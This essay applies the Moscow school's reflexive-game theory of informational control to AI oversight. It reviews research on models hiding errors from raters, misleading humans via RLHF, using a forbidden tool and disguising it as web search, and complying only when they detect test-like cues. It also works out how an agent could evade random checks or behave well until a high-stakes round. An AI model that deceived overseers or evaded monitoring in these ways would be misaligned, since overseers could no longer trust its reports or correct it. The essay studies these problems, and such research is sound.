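This doesn't rule out simpler schemes. The middleman who misreports a price to a manufacturer changes only a first-order belief, and a firm that hears what its competitor expects needs only two steps of reasoning.

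### Testing stability

These experiments do not test the school's other main idea, that a false belief lasts as long as nobody sees anything unexpected. The earlier example of three agents, two of whom misjudge each colleague's choice but are right about the total, would be a suitable test of it.

An experimenter could induce these beliefs and have the same people play repeatedly. Participants who see only the total should keep choosing the same actions, while those who see each choice should revise their false beliefs. The experimenter would also have to ask participants what they believe, because in this game the false beliefs lead to the same actions as the true equilibrium.

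Novikov suggests that simulated players based on language models could make business games cheaper to run. Simulated players could help refine the design of such an experiment, but only human participants could show whether people's false beliefs last as long as the theory predicts.

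## Can the governed agent be the one who shapes the governor's beliefs?

In the models so far, the governor (the overseeing party) usually chooses what the governed agents (the parties it oversees) believe. But a governed agent often has the better opportunity to shape the governor's beliefs. A contractor knows its own costs and a bank knows its own loans, while their governors rely partly on what they report and how they behave. The Moscow school has no general theory of a governed agent that manipulates its governor's beliefs, but it has developed several parts of one.

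### Rules that make honesty pay

Burkov's fair play principle deals with agents who might misreport facts about themselves. The principal asks each agent for its preferences and gives it the best plan according to its report, so an agent that lies gains nothing and may get a plan that suits it less well. Formally, the principal chooses agent i's plan from a menu X_i(s_−i), where s_−i denotes the other agents' reports. Agent i's own report determines which item it gets but can't change the menu. According to Novikov's survey, Burkov and Enaleev proved in 1985 that honesty is best for every agent, whatever the others report, exactly when such menus exist.

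In the earlier model of resource allocation, three agents who wanted 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 of one unit exaggerated because the principal scaled their requests down in proportion. Suppose the principal instead gives each agent what it asks for up to a common ceiling, set so that the shares add up to one unit. If the others request honestly, the first agent can get anything up to 0.35, the second up to 0.4 and the third up to 0.5, so each does best to ask for what it really wants. They get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same division as before, but now the principal also learns that the third agent wanted 0.6.

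Under such a rule, nobody can change an agent's report by changing what it believes about the other agents, because reporting honestly is its best choice whatever the others do. With a single agent, the principal can always find a fair play rule that serves it at least as well as any other planning rule. With several agents, the school has proved this only for particular classes of rules, and Novikov describes the general question as open.

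Fair play protects the principal only against false reports. The agent must also carry out its plan, and the school's models ensure this by penalizing departures from it. The principal can impose these penalties only if it sees what the agent did.

Novikov's lecture defines a weaker property, reflexive strategy-proofness. A rule has this property if, for every type an agent might have, there are beliefs about the other agents under which the agent would report its type truthfully. The principal then gets honest reports by influencing beliefs instead of changing the rule.

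In the lecture's example, two agents send requests s_1 and s_2, and the rule gives them s_1 − s_2/2 and s_2 − s_1/2. Suppose they want 3 and 6. If this is common knowledge, they exaggerate and request 8 and 10, which gives them what they want. An agent would make an honest request only if it expected the other to request nothing. The principal can create that expectation by persuading each agent that the other wants nothing and believes it is common knowledge that neither wants anything. The principal doesn't need to know the agents' types, because the same message works for every type.

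The agents then request 3 and 6, and the principal learns the truth. But the rule gives them only 0 and 4.5, so if they see what they receive, they will know after one round that the story was false. Honesty can last under fair play, but here it depends on the agents believing the story.

### The customer and the contractor

In the 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili examine a case in which a contractor knows more than the customer hiring it. The customer offers a fixed price for an amount of work y. The contractor's costs depend on its efficiency θ, which only the contractor knows. In the book's example, the work is worth y to the customer and costs the contractor y²/2θ.

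If the contractor's efficiency θ were common knowledge, the customer would order θ units, the amount y that maximizes y − y²/2θ, and pay just enough to cover the cost, θ/2. A customer who believes that the efficiency is θ_b therefore orders θ_b units and offers θ_b/2. The contractor accepts if this covers its actual cost, which it does when θ_b is no higher than θ.

| Efficiency the customer believes in | Work ordered | Price offered | Contractor's real cost | Contractor's profit | Customer's profit |
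|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 | Refuses | 0 |

Any belief up to 8 leads to a stable equilibrium, because the customer expects the contractor to accept and the contractor does. Any price up to 4 can therefore be stable, depending on the customer's beliefs. The customer also earns exactly the profit it expected.

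Novikov and Chkhartishvili don't ask who would want to create such a belief. They call the contractor essentially passive, since it can only accept or refuse the one contract it is offered. But the contractor has an interest in what the customer believes, because its profit, θ_b(θ − θ_b)/2θ, is highest when the customer believes the efficiency is half its true value. A contractor that could influence this belief would therefore make its efficiency appear to be 4. Compared with the case where the customer knows the truth, the contractor would gain 1 and the customer would lose 2.

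Preparing for the worst case, which is one option in the book, doesn't protect the customer. If the customer knows only that θ lies between 4 and 8, it will act as if θ were 4, so the contractor gets what it wants without having to say anything.

The book also mentions offering a menu of contracts, which is how fair play works with a single agent. Suppose the customer knows that θ is either 4 or 8, and offers a choice between 4 units of work for a price of 2 and 8 units for a price of 5. A contractor with an efficiency of 4 takes the small contract, because the large one would cost it 8. A contractor with an efficiency of 8 earns 1 from either, so a slightly higher price for the large contract would make it choose that one. The customer then learns how efficient the contractor is, and earns 3 from the efficient one instead of 2. The efficient contractor still earns 1, which is in effect its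 payment for revealing its efficiency.

### When the party that shapes beliefs also plays

The school's usual principal stands outside the agents' game, whereas a governed agent plays in it. Let a be the agent and g the governor. The agent wants the governor to hold beliefs that lead to a favourable action x_g, but the agent's payoff, f_a(θ, x_a, x_g), also depends on its own action x_a. The governor, for its part, responds to the phantom agent ga, which is the governed agent as the governor imagines it. For the governor's false belief to last, it must see what it expected to see:

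w_g(θ_g, x_ga, x_g) = w_g(θ, x_a, x_g).

Here w_g is the governor's observation function, θ_g is its belief about the agent's type, and x_ga is the action it expects. The right side contains the agent's real action, so the agent must either behave like the phantom or make sure the governor can't see the difference. An outside principal doesn't face this constraint, because nothing it does during the game can contradict its message.

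The middleman who misreported a price was an intermediate case. The middleman had a stake in the manufacturer's output, but after sending the message only had to make a payment that matched the reported price.

The governor also has more reason to be suspicious than the agents in most of the school's models. Those agents have beliefs about one another but none about the principal. The governed agent is a player in the game, so the governor must have beliefs about it and may consider whether it is trying to mislead the governor.

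### Shaping beliefs through behaviour

A governed agent may influence the governor through actions the governor sees, without sending any message. Geraskin models this among competing firms in *Information Control of Player Strategy in N Persons Oligopoly Game* (2025). All the firms but one act together as the "Centre" and try to steer the remaining firm. Unlike the school's usual principal, the Centre consists of players in the game.

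The rivals want to change S, the amount by which the steered firm expects their output to change when it makes one more unit. In Novikov's description, they act for one period as if their own expectations were different, and the steered firm draws its conclusions from their behavior. With two firms, linear demand and linear costs, the steered firm will come to believe S if its rival pretends to expect a reaction of −1/S − 2.

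This formula can be derived using the earlier market, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 30. A firm that expects the reaction s makes (70 − Q)/(2 + s) units when its competitor makes Q, so it cuts its output by 1/(2 + s) for each extra unit the competitor makes. Setting −1/(2 + s) equal to S and solving for s gives s = −1/S − 2.

Suppose firm 1 believes that S is −1/2, so it makes 35 units, and firm 2 makes 17.5. Firm 2 wants firm 1 to think that firm 2 is less willing to give way, for example that S is −1/4. To do this, it must pretend to expect a reaction of 4 − 2 = 2. A firm with this expectation would respond to 35 units by making only 35/4 = 8.75 units.

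| Period | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 35 | 17.5 | 306 |
| While firm 2 pretends | 35 | 8.75 | 230 |
| Afterwards, if firm 1 keeps its new belief | 28 | 21 | 441 |

Firm 2 gives up 77 in one period and then gains 135 in every later one, but only if firm 1 stops learning. A rival that really had the pretended expectation would respond to 28 units by making 10.5, not 21. If firm 1 interprets the 21 units the same way it interpreted firm 2's first output, it will go back to its old belief.

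Firm 2 can't solve this by pretending forever. If it kept to the pretended rule, firm 1's most profitable output would be 35, and firm 2 would earn 230, less than before it started pretending. False behaviour reduces the deceiver's payoff for as long as it lasts, whereas a false message may not reduce it at all. A governor that keeps watching can therefore make some deceptions unprofitable even if it can't detect them.

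### An illustration with light and full checks

The following game is an illustration with invented payoffs. A governor chooses whether to check an agent's work lightly or fully, and the agent simultaneously chooses whether to comply or shirk. A reliable agent always complies. The table shows the payoffs when the agent is unreliable, with the governor's first.

| | Agent complies | Agent shirks |
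|---|---|---|
| Light check | 3, 1 | −3, 3 |
| Full check | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |

Suppose the governor thinks it is common knowledge that the agent is reliable, so it checks lightly and expects to earn 3. The agent is in fact unreliable and knows what the governor believes, so it shirks and earns 3. The governor earns −3, but after a light check it sees only the agent's report, which is clean whether or not the agent complied.

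This equilibrium is stable because each player gets what it expected. The governor gets a clean report, while the agent and the reliable phantom that the governor imagines both get a light check. The equilibrium is also false, because a governor who knew the truth would respond to shirking with a full check. In the school's notation, the graph is a ← g ↔ ga. The customer and the contractor have the same graph, since the customer also imagines a contractor that shares its view of the game.

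If the agent's type were common knowledge, neither side could settle on one action. The agent would shirk under light checks, the governor would switch to full checks, the agent would comply, and the governor would return to light checks. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions.

Let p be the probability of a full check. Complying earns the agent 1 − p on average and shirking earns it 3 − 4p, and the two are equal when p is 2/3. Let q be the probability that the agent shirks. A light check earns the governor 3 − 6q on average and a full check earns it 2 − q, and the two are equal when q is 1/5. At these probabilities, the governor averages 1.8 and the agent 1/3.

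The false belief therefore lowers the governor's payoff by 4.8 per round and raises the agent's by 2.67. An unreliable agent would be willing to spend up to 2.67 per round to maintain it.

The agent still shirks sometimes even when the governor knows the truth. If the governor could bind itself to making a full check slightly more than two thirds of the time, the agent would always comply and the governor's average payoff would be about 2.33. This resembles fair play, in which the principal also fixes the rules before the agent acts.

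### What the governor needs to see

The false equilibrium persists because the governor observes the same thing whether the agent complies or shirks. More or longer reports of the same kind would not help. The governor needs to observe something that differs between the two cases.

| What the governor sees | What it expects | What happens if the agent shirks | Does the false belief survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
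| The agent's report | Clean | Clean | Yes |
| Its own payoff | 3 | −3 | No |
| The agent's action | Compliance | Shirking | No |
| The agent's action in 5% of rounds, chosen at random | Compliance | Nothing unusual until the first inspection | For 19 rounds on average |

The school's definition doesn't directly cover random inspection, because its observation function gives only one observation for each outcome. A natural extension is to call an equilibrium stable only if no possible observation would surprise the governor. By that standard, even rare inspections eventually break the false equilibrium, although the governor may lose a lot first.

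Exposing an unreliable agent takes far fewer inspections than deterring it. If the governor fully checks the agent in 5% of rounds, shirking still earns the agent 2.8 on average and complying only 0.95, so the agent keeps shirking until it is caught. To deter it in a single round, the governor would have to inspect more than two thirds of the time.

The inspections must also be unpredictable. If the agent could tell when an inspection was coming, it would comply in those rounds and shirk in the rest. The governor would then see compliance at every inspection, so its false belief would be stable again and it would average −2.75.

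Letting the governor decide when to inspect creates a further difficulty. A governor who is certain that the agent is reliable expects to earn 3 from a light check and 2 from a full one, so it expects to lose 1 with each inspection. If its belief is false, it therefore has a reason to avoid the observation that would correct it. Someone has to fix the inspection rate before the governor forms a view of this particular agent.

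These cases suggest a rule for designing oversight: choose observations under which no harmful false equilibrium is stable. A false equilibrium is harmful if the governor earns less than it would if the truth were common knowledge. To apply the rule, a designer can go through the following steps:

1. List the false beliefs about the agent that the governor might hold.
2. For each one, work out what the governor would do and how the agent would really respond.
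3. Compare what the governor would expect to see with what it would actually see.
4. If the two are the same and the governor is worse off than under the truth, add an observation that tells them apart.

In the game of light and full checks, the governor can discover its mistake by seeing its own payoff, but this doesn't work in every game. The customer who underestimates the contractor's efficiency expects a profit of 2 and earns 2, so it never finds out that it could have earned 4. A governor can detect an unexpected loss from its own payoff, but not a missed gain that it didn't know was possible. To discover its mistake, the customer would need to see the contractor's costs, which would be 1 instead of the expected 2.

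The earlier theorem that rules out false equilibria helps with the last step. It requires that other players affect a player's payoff only through what that player sees of their actions. This condition holds if the governor sees whether the agent complied, but not if it sees only the agent's report, because the governor's payoff depends on what the agent did rather than what it reported.

The customer sees only whether the contractor accepts the offer actually made. This does not meet the condition, because the contractor's full plan of action covers every offer the customer might make. To learn more of the plan, the customer would have to experiment with other offers.

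### Behaving well now to be trusted later

Experiments and inspections work in these examples because the agent thinks only about the current round. As Novikov notes, informational equilibrium is static. It does not model an agent that behaves well now to preserve a belief it can exploit later, and this is the main gap in applying the theory to governed agents.

Suppose the game of light and full checks lasts ten rounds and the governor sees its own payoff after each one. The governor trusts the agent until something unexpected happens, and from then on both play the equilibrium under common knowledge. An unreliable agent that shirks at once earns 3 in the first round and 1/3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 6. If it complies for nine rounds and shirks in the last, it earns 1 in each of the nine and then 3, for a total of 12.

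For nine rounds, this agent behaves exactly as a reliable one would, so observing it more closely during those rounds can't expose it. The one-shot theory predicts that an unreliable agent facing a light check shirks immediately, so a governor who relied on that theory would wrongly take the first good round as proof of reliability.

This patience harms the governor when the agent can wait for a round with unusually high stakes. If all ten rounds have equal stakes, the governor earns 3 in each of the first nine and loses 3 in the last, for a total of 24. That is more than the 18 it would earn if it knew the truth from the start. But if the last round's stakes are k times as high for both sides, the governor earns 27 − 3k, compared with 16.2 + 1.8k if it knew the truth, so it is worse off when k is above 2.25.

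The contractor can have a similar reason to hide what it can do. Suppose its efficiency is 8 but the customer believes it is 4, and the customer tests this belief by offering 6 units of work for 3. In a single round the contractor would accept and earn 0.75, which would show that its efficiency is at least 6. But if the customer then kept making this larger offer, the contractor would earn 0.75 in each later round instead of 1, so it does better to refuse if it expects more than three further rounds. The customer would take the refusal as confirming its false belief.

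A menu of contracts has the same problem. An efficient contractor that chooses 8 units for 5 reveals its efficiency, and in the next round the customer can offer 4 for the same work. The contractor then earns 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas it would earn 1 every round if it chose the small contract. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Because of it, fair play works over several rounds only if the governor also promises not to use what it learns against the agent.

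The school does have dynamic models that address part of this. Novikov's survey describes work by A. V. Shchepkin on "farsighted" agents, who consider future periods when they choose what to do now. In work by Burkov and V. V. Tsyganov, the principal doesn't know an agent's capabilities and keeps revising its estimate from the agent's results. They call such a mechanism progressive if a farsighted agent gains by using its full potential instead of understating its results to get easier plans later.

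A progressive mechanism removes one reason for an agent to hide its ability. But in Novikov's account, the principal in these models revises its estimate by a fixed procedure. It doesn't reason about why the agent performs as it does, so the models have no phantom agents and no beliefs about beliefs.

A governor facing a patient agent needs that kind of reasoning. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent is unreliable, and that an unreliable agent would comply for nine rounds and shirk in the tenth. Nine good rounds should leave its estimate at 30%, because both kinds of agent would comply in those rounds. A full check is better when the chance of shirking is above 20%, so the governor should check fully in the last round. But an unreliable agent that foresees this would comply in the last round or shirk earlier, and the governor would have to allow for that too. Finding an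 equilibrium would require working out both sides' choices and the governor's changing beliefs over all ten rounds together.

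## Does this describe AI systems that mislead their overseers?

Nobody appears to have applied the Moscow school's theory to the oversight of AI systems. Novikov comes closest. He observes that language models form beliefs about what the people they talk to believe, and he considers awareness structures applicable to controlling them, but he gives no model. The AI research he reviews covers auctions over machine-written text, pricing programs that arrive at high prices without being told to collude, and the use of social choice and contract theory to align AI systems with human goals. None of it concerns systems that mislead their overseers.

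AI researchers have built their own models of that problem. Neither they nor the Moscow theorists have published a result matching those models to the Moscow theory, so the match is an inference.

### A rater who sees only the log

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the model to get high scores from that program. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the raters see only part of what the model did. Most parts of the Moscow theory have a counterpart in that analysis.

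| Moscow theory | Counterpart in Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| State of nature | Everything that actually happened in a session |
| Observation function | The rule that determines what the rater sees of it |
| Awareness structure | The probabilities the rater gives to each possible course of events |
| Phantom agent | The rater's prior idea of how the model behaves |
| Principal's choice of beliefs | Training, which selects the behaviour with the best expected rating |
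| Stability | No separate condition, but in the examples the rater considers only explanations that fit the log |

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts another 1. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

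If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. A rater who thinks the two are equally likely values the session at −2. A logged failure is worth −4, so the rater prefers the log that omits CUDA.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
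|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the assistant that hides its errors. It would do so for any rater who believed that fewer than five sixths of the logs that showed no errors were hiding a failure.

By analogy with the earlier definitions, this outcome is stable, because no log ever surprises the rater, but it is also false. A rater who knew that this assistant always tries, and always hides its failures, would value a silent log at −5. The rater would then no longer overrate hiding errors, and training would select the assistant that logs them. A list of the commands the assistant ran would help the rater, but checking whether CUDA is on the computer wouldn't, because it is missing in both cases.

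Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If training selects a behaviour worse than the truly best one, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that it gets a better rating while making the rater overestimate it more. Overjustification means that it sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the underlying idea as an inequality. Inferior behaviour can look best only if the rater's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the CUDA example, the error is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

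Overjustification shows that suspicion can do harm too. Suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed and that the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 90% of the time. The assistant should now stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but this rater values stopping at −4.4. A logged attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects the logged attempt, even though its only advantage is showing that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

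A rater who trusts an assistant too much can end up rewarding it for doing nothing. In another of the examples, the log records failures but not successes. A successful installation is worth 5, a failure is worth −1, and half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth 2 on average. A rater who thinks an empty log means a 90% chance of success values it at 4.5. An assistant that never tries always leaves the log empty, so it gets the best rating.

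Lang and colleagues also simulated training that takes the rater's limited view into account. This training found the truly best behaviour in three of four settings. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show how much each kind of success is worth.

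### Hiding information for the overseer's benefit

The assistant in these examples gains from the rater's mistakes. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide anything. Such an assistant often reveals more information instead. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human can't tell whether the installation worked, so it is best not to run the experiment, and the human gains nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average.

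But sometimes the best assistant does hide information. In another example, a human wants to install one of several available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list the human sees. If five versions are available and two would work, a human who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the three that wouldn't work, the human always succeeds.

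This human takes the list at face value, much as most agents in the Moscow models take the principal's messages. The human may falsely believe that the missing versions are unavailable, and nothing in the example corrects this belief, but the belief does no harm. A stable false belief therefore doesn't show by itself that an assistant is working against its overseer. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it can tell the human everything it knows without any loss and the human makes the best use of that information.

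That proof doesn't cover people who make mistakes. Suppose the better of two settings is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse is worth nothing. A manual gives the exact values, while a short summary names only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues use a standard formula in which people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. Under one version of it, people average 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because people with the manual can see when the difference is small and then make more mistakes.

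They speak of "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy (its rule for choosing actions) may be less certain but isn't systematically wrong. If the policy changes between rounds, the human also needs to know how it changes.

Raters are rarely in that position, and training can make an accurate belief false. Suppose that, before training, the assistant in the CUDA example stops after the drivers in a third of sessions and tries with errors hidden in the rest. Half of the attempts fail, so a silent log is equally likely to come from an early stop or a hidden failure, as the rater believes. Training then favours hidden attempts until the assistant never stops early. Every silent log now comes from a hidden failure, but the logs look the same as before, so the rater has no reason to revise that belief. In the Moscow school's terms, the rater's phantom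 of the assistant has become out of date, although nobody sent a false message.

### What experiments have found

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

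| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly rose in any of the three cases. The raters had not become careless either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause.

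The programming task is close to a direct case of stability. An earlier trial had shown that raters mostly ran a few simple tests, so the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the untrained model's program.

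Li and colleagues provide newer evidence from models that use tools. They gave three small models questions to research and a tool that revealed the correct answers, but did not allow the models to use that tool. Training rewarded success at the task without penalizing use of the tool.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool before training | After training | After training, used it and presented the result as ordinary web search |
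|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.2% |

The behavior in the last column comes closest to manipulating a governor's beliefs. In most cases the models broke the rule without presenting the result as if it came from a web search. This deception was unnecessary because the reward did not depend on how they found the answer.

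Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but their figures contradict this. In a role-playing task, each model played a professional with a hidden motive or a concealed mistake and had to answer a user's questions. Training raised the rate of deceptive answers from 88% to 93% for Gemma-3-4B but lowered it from 81% to 77% for Qwen3-4B and from 69% to 31% for Qwen3-8B. The margins of error are wide, so only the change for Qwen3-8B looks substantial. Training on a partial view is dangerous only where misleading behaviour gets better ratings than honest behaviour, and that varies from task to task.

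All of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce misleading outputs, but not how often it does so in those systems.

### Misleading without intending to

None of these results requires a model that wants to deceive anyone. Suppose 100 programs consist of 40 correct ones, 20 wrong ones that pass the rater's tests, and 40 wrong ones that fail. The rater catches two thirds of the wrong programs. If a filter first discards every program that fails, 40 correct and 20 wrong ones remain, and the rater catches none of the wrong ones. The filter has no beliefs or goals, but it selects for stability because it keeps exactly the programs that never contradict what the rater expects of a correct one.

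Reinforcement learning works partly as a filter, since it makes highly rated outputs more likely. But filtering alone would also have raised the share of correct programs, here from 40% to 67%. Correctness barely rose in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so training must also have moved the models toward wrong answers that look right.

Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. Lang and colleagues use a broad one by Park and colleagues, under which a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts this definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse for explaining why a model behaved as it did. Such an explanation requires showing that the model selected the misleading behaviour for its expected effect on someone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds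 that a deceiver must privately have an accurate picture of the facts.

Wen and colleagues' results don't settle whether their models had such a picture. They tried a method for detecting signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs. Their model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or the method may have relied on the wrong signs.

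Ward and colleagues' *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) uses causal models of games to define deception as intentional. These models specify what each player can observe, which corresponds to the observation function. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test for intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been certain anyway. In its example, an army defends its position even when weak so that the enemy will think it strong and not attack. The army intends to prevent the attack, because it would retreat when weak if the enemy were certain not to attack.

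Whether the assistant that hides errors meets the test depends on whether training can adapt or only the finished model can. If every session had received the same high rating from the start, training would have given no advantage to hiding errors. But the finished model might go on hiding them even if its ratings no longer depended on the log, which would make the behaviour a habit rather than an intention. A model that stopped hiding errors as soon as it learned that its ratings no longer depended on the log would meet the test.

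The Moscow theory's stability condition applies whether or not the model intends to mislead, since it compares only what the governor expects with what the governor sees. Intention matters when the governor changes the observation function. If the rater begins to see every command, a model that hides errors only out of habit will keep hiding them and the rater will catch it, at least until further training selects for whatever the rater still can't see. A model that intends to mislead may adapt at once. The difference is not absolute, because Wen and colleagues' trained model passed tests that raters wrote only afterwards.

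Researchers can also design an agent to mislead an observer, which *AI Deception* (2025) calls deceptive reinforcement learning. In one form, dissimulation, the agent chooses actions that are worse for its real goal but would be best for another, so that the observer infers the wrong goal. Geraskin's firm did the same when it cut its output for one period to mislead its rival about how the firm reacts.

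### Where the theory's assumptions fail

The theory takes each agent's beliefs and payoffs as given, but neither is specified for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. To test whether a model misleads on purpose, an experimenter would want to change its beliefs and see whether its answers change. But the model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The experimenter then can't easily tell whether the model's beliefs have changed, it is playing a role, or it is deliberately trying to mislead.

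This makes it hard to fill in the agent's side of the awareness structure. The governor's side is easier, because one can ask raters what they expect and record what they see. Novikov recognizes part of the difficulty. He expects theories of learning agents to need new solution concepts, based on where learning leads instead of on Nash equilibrium. One of his open problems is to determine when a stable informational equilibrium is the end point of a learning process, and which false beliefs survive that process. The experiments with human raters bear on this question, although in them the model learns and the rater holds the false beliefs.

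The theory also assumes that the observation functions are common knowledge. This assumption fails when an AI model suspects it is being tested but doesn't know whether anyone is watching, and its overseer may not know what it suspects.

In the earlier game of light and full checks, with random full checks in 5% of rounds, an unreliable agent that couldn't recognize them shirked for 19 rounds on average before exposure. Suppose a detail, such as an oddly artificial task, appears in 90% of the rounds with full checks and 1% of the others. When the agent notices this detail, the chance of a full check is 83%, more than the two thirds needed to deter it, so it complies. Otherwise the chance is about 0.5%, so it shirks. The governor now sees compliance in nine out of ten full checks, and the agent lasts 199 rounds on average before exposure, shirking in most of them.

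One could extend the theory by treating whether someone is checking as part of the uncertain state, with one possible world for each answer. The result then depends heavily on how the agent handles uncertainty. Under the school's worst-case rule, an agent that can't rule out a check always complies, because it could lose 1 by shirking and can't lose anything by complying. Under the probabilistic version, it behaves as just calculated. A governor who relied on the worst-case rule would conclude that the possibility of a check was enough to ensure compliance.

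Suspicion can also help the governor. A model that believed nearly every task was a test would comply nearly all the time, including when nobody was checking. That would be informational control of the original kind, with the governor as the principal and the model holding the false belief. It would last only until the model learned to tell tests from other tasks.
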